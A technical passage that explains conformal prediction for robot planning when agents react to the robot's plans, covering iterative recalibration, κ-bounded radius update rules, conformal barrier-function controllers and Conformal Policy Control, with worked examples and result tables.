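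They argue that the constant for calibration is at most one under mild assumptions, but a quantile can change much more than an average. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres in 95 per cent of runs and 1.5 metres in the rest. If the error rises from 0.5 to 1.5 metres in another 1 per cent of runs, the average rises by only one centimetre, but the bound for δ = 0.05 rises by a metre. The condition therefore also requires an error distribution with no such gap near the quantile.

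Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that cross a circular area while avoiding each other. Only one vehicle used conformal margins in the two-vehicle tests, but all of them did in the three-vehicle tests. One-time calibration used 1,000 runs, and the iterative methods split the same number across four rounds. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

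| Method | Errors outside the region, two vehicles (limit 15%) | Success, two vehicles | Errors outside the region, three vehicles (limit 10%) | Success, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated each round | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

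Ignoring the reaction made the regions far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three, so a reaction doesn't always make the old bound too small. With three vehicles, recalibration alone restored most of the coverage but did not raise the success rate. The success rate improved only when the predictor also learned from the new runs.

The guarantee applies only once the process has settled. In the three-vehicle case, the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past their stopping rule, which suggests that the equilibrium is unstable. Choosing the round with the best results would introduce selection bias, so a planner chosen this way needs to be tested on new runs.

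*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* also alternates between planning and calibrating predictions of human motion for the resulting plan. In simulations at different crowd densities, the robot balanced efficiency and social behaviour well. However, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say the method's guarantee holds only after the alternation converges, which is not certain in general.

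### Updates small enough for the old data to remain valid

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep each round safe by limiting how much people's behaviour can change from one round to the next. They start with a radius r_0 large enough to be safe. In round j, the robot uses radius r_j, and the engineers calibrate a bound C_j on the resulting runs. The next radius must satisfy

r_{j+1} ≥ C_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

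The constant κ limits how much any prediction error can grow when the radius changes by one metre. It is the product of how strongly the robot's inputs respond to the radius and how far the other agents move in response to those inputs. A pedestrian with the same intentions as in the old runs would therefore have an error at most κ|r_{j+1} − r_j| larger under the new plan, so the old runs still give a valid bound.

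The new radius appears on both sides, but the smallest solution is simple. If C_j ≤ r_j, the radius can shrink to

r_{j+1} = (C_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ).

If C_j > r_j, it has to grow to (C_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ), which requires κ < 1.

In the swerving example, the true κ is 0.1. Suppose the engineers cautiously assume 0.3 and start with a radius of 2.5 metres, which keeps the robot three metres away. The table compares their rule with plain recalibration, which always uses the latest C_j.

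| Radius in metres in round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recalibration: used | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plain recalibration: needed for 95% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| With allowance: used | 2.50 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| With allowance: needed for 95% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Plain recalibration gives only 80 per cent coverage in round 1. The rule with the allowance stays above the required radius throughout and approaches nearly the same final value. The convergence theorem requires κ < 1/3, which is stricter than the condition for safety. The drone study used κ = 0.6, so the theorem did not apply, but the radius still settled near one metre.

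Finding κ is the hardest part. The paper's worst-case formula for the reaction multiplies sensitivities over all time steps and can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For the simulated pedestrian in its main experiment, we calculate a value of about 190, even counting only positions at least 0.8 units from the car. By that bound, changing the car's speed by 0.1 could move the pedestrian by 19 units. Engineers can estimate the sensitivity from data instead, but safety then depends on the estimate. The simple rule also fails if a slightly larger radius makes the planner switch from passing on the left to passing on the right. For such planners, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a slower method that tries different radii and computes how much the plan changes.

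Each round needs a fresh set of independent runs. The paper uses the simple calibration-conditional formula, which at δ = 0.05 requires about ten times as many runs as Vovk's exact version. The chances of an unlucky calibration set add up across rounds, so 20 rounds at 95 per cent confidence give no useful assurance that all 20 bounds are valid.

In the main experiment, a car and a pedestrian interacted for 50 steps. The pedestrian moved away more strongly as the car came closer, and the predictor ignored this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, with δ = 0.1. The researchers' rule settled at a radius of about 0.78, and its coverage was at or above the target in every round. Coverage under plain recalibration fell to almost zero in the early rounds, then recovered. Two rules that kept using a bound from the start had a radius of about 0.54 and lower travel costs, but their coverage also fell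 to almost zero.

Coverage collapses so completely because the simulated pedestrian's random motion is small compared with its reaction. The reaction adds the same error to nearly every run, so nearly every run fails once that error exceeds the radius. The figures do not measure how often collisions occur.

### The same circle without other agents

A controller can also change the errors in its own motion model. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to control barrier functions and control Lyapunov functions. A control Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its target state and must decrease over time.

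Their simplest example shows how a calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay at or above zero. In the model, a positive input increases x, but in reality it decreases x. During calibration, the controller applies a constant input of −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The calibrated error bound for δ = 0.1 is about 1.34. To keep x safe under the model, a barrier controller with this margin applies an input of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. In reality this drives x down, and every run becomes unsafe within two seconds.

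The same update rule addresses this, with κ now limiting how much the model error can change with the margin. The researchers tested it on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs in each of 20 rounds. They wanted the model error to stay within the margin in 90 per cent of runs. It did so in 66.8 per cent of runs with a single calibration, 87.2 per cent with plain recalibration and 99.8 per cent with the update rule. No run ended in a collision under any of the three methods, so the test shows a difference in the validity of the bounds but not in safety.

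Much of the excess above 90 per cent comes from the same simple formula, which here takes the 198th smallest of 200 scores as the bound. In a second test, with an inverted pendulum, calibrating once also worked well, so the iteration is not always necessary.

### Limiting how often the robot tries something new

The iterative methods need a limit on how strongly people react. *Conformal Policy Control* instead uses the known probabilities with which the robot chooses its actions. It starts from two randomised policies, one known to be safe and a new one expected to perform better. If we treat each encounter as one data point and each complete plan as one action, the way people respond to a given plan is part of the environment, so changing the policy changes only how often the robot uses each plan.

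The method limits how much more likely the new policy can make any plan than the safe policy does. It caps each plan's new probability at b times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. To estimate the risk for each b, it reweights the safe policy's runs and adds a term for the worst possible new run. It raises b until the estimate would exceed the user's limit.

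Suppose the safe policy passes close to pedestrians in 10 per cent of encounters, and near misses occur in 8 per cent of close passes and 1 per cent of wide ones. Its overall near-miss rate is 1.7 per cent. A new policy that passes close in 80 per cent of encounters would have a near-miss rate of 6.6 per cent. To keep the rate within a limit of 5 per cent, the cap can be at most about 2.67, and the robot then passes close in 57 per cent of encounters. The correction for finite data lowers the cap slightly.

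Engineers don't need to estimate how far pedestrians swerve, but the safe policy must already have made some close passes. In 1,000 runs, it makes about 100 close passes, including eight near misses, and the estimate for the bolder policy depends mostly on these passes. An ordinary MPC planner always chooses the same plan in the same situation, so engineers would first have to randomize its choices.

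The proof also adds a term that depends on how much the cap changes when one calibration run is replaced. If the relative change averages 1 per cent, a nominal limit of 5 per cent becomes 5.95 per cent. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. They cover medical question answering, the selection of training data and the design of molecular sequences, not robots among people. In the sequence task, more than 80 per cent of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. Moderate limits on the risk of infeasible proposals slightly improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials.

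For a robot in a public square, the most doubtful assumption is that people keep responding to the same plan in the same way. Residents who meet the robot every day may learn that it always gives way and start to walk in front of it. The old runs would then understate the risk of a close pass, even if the robot's policy had not changed.
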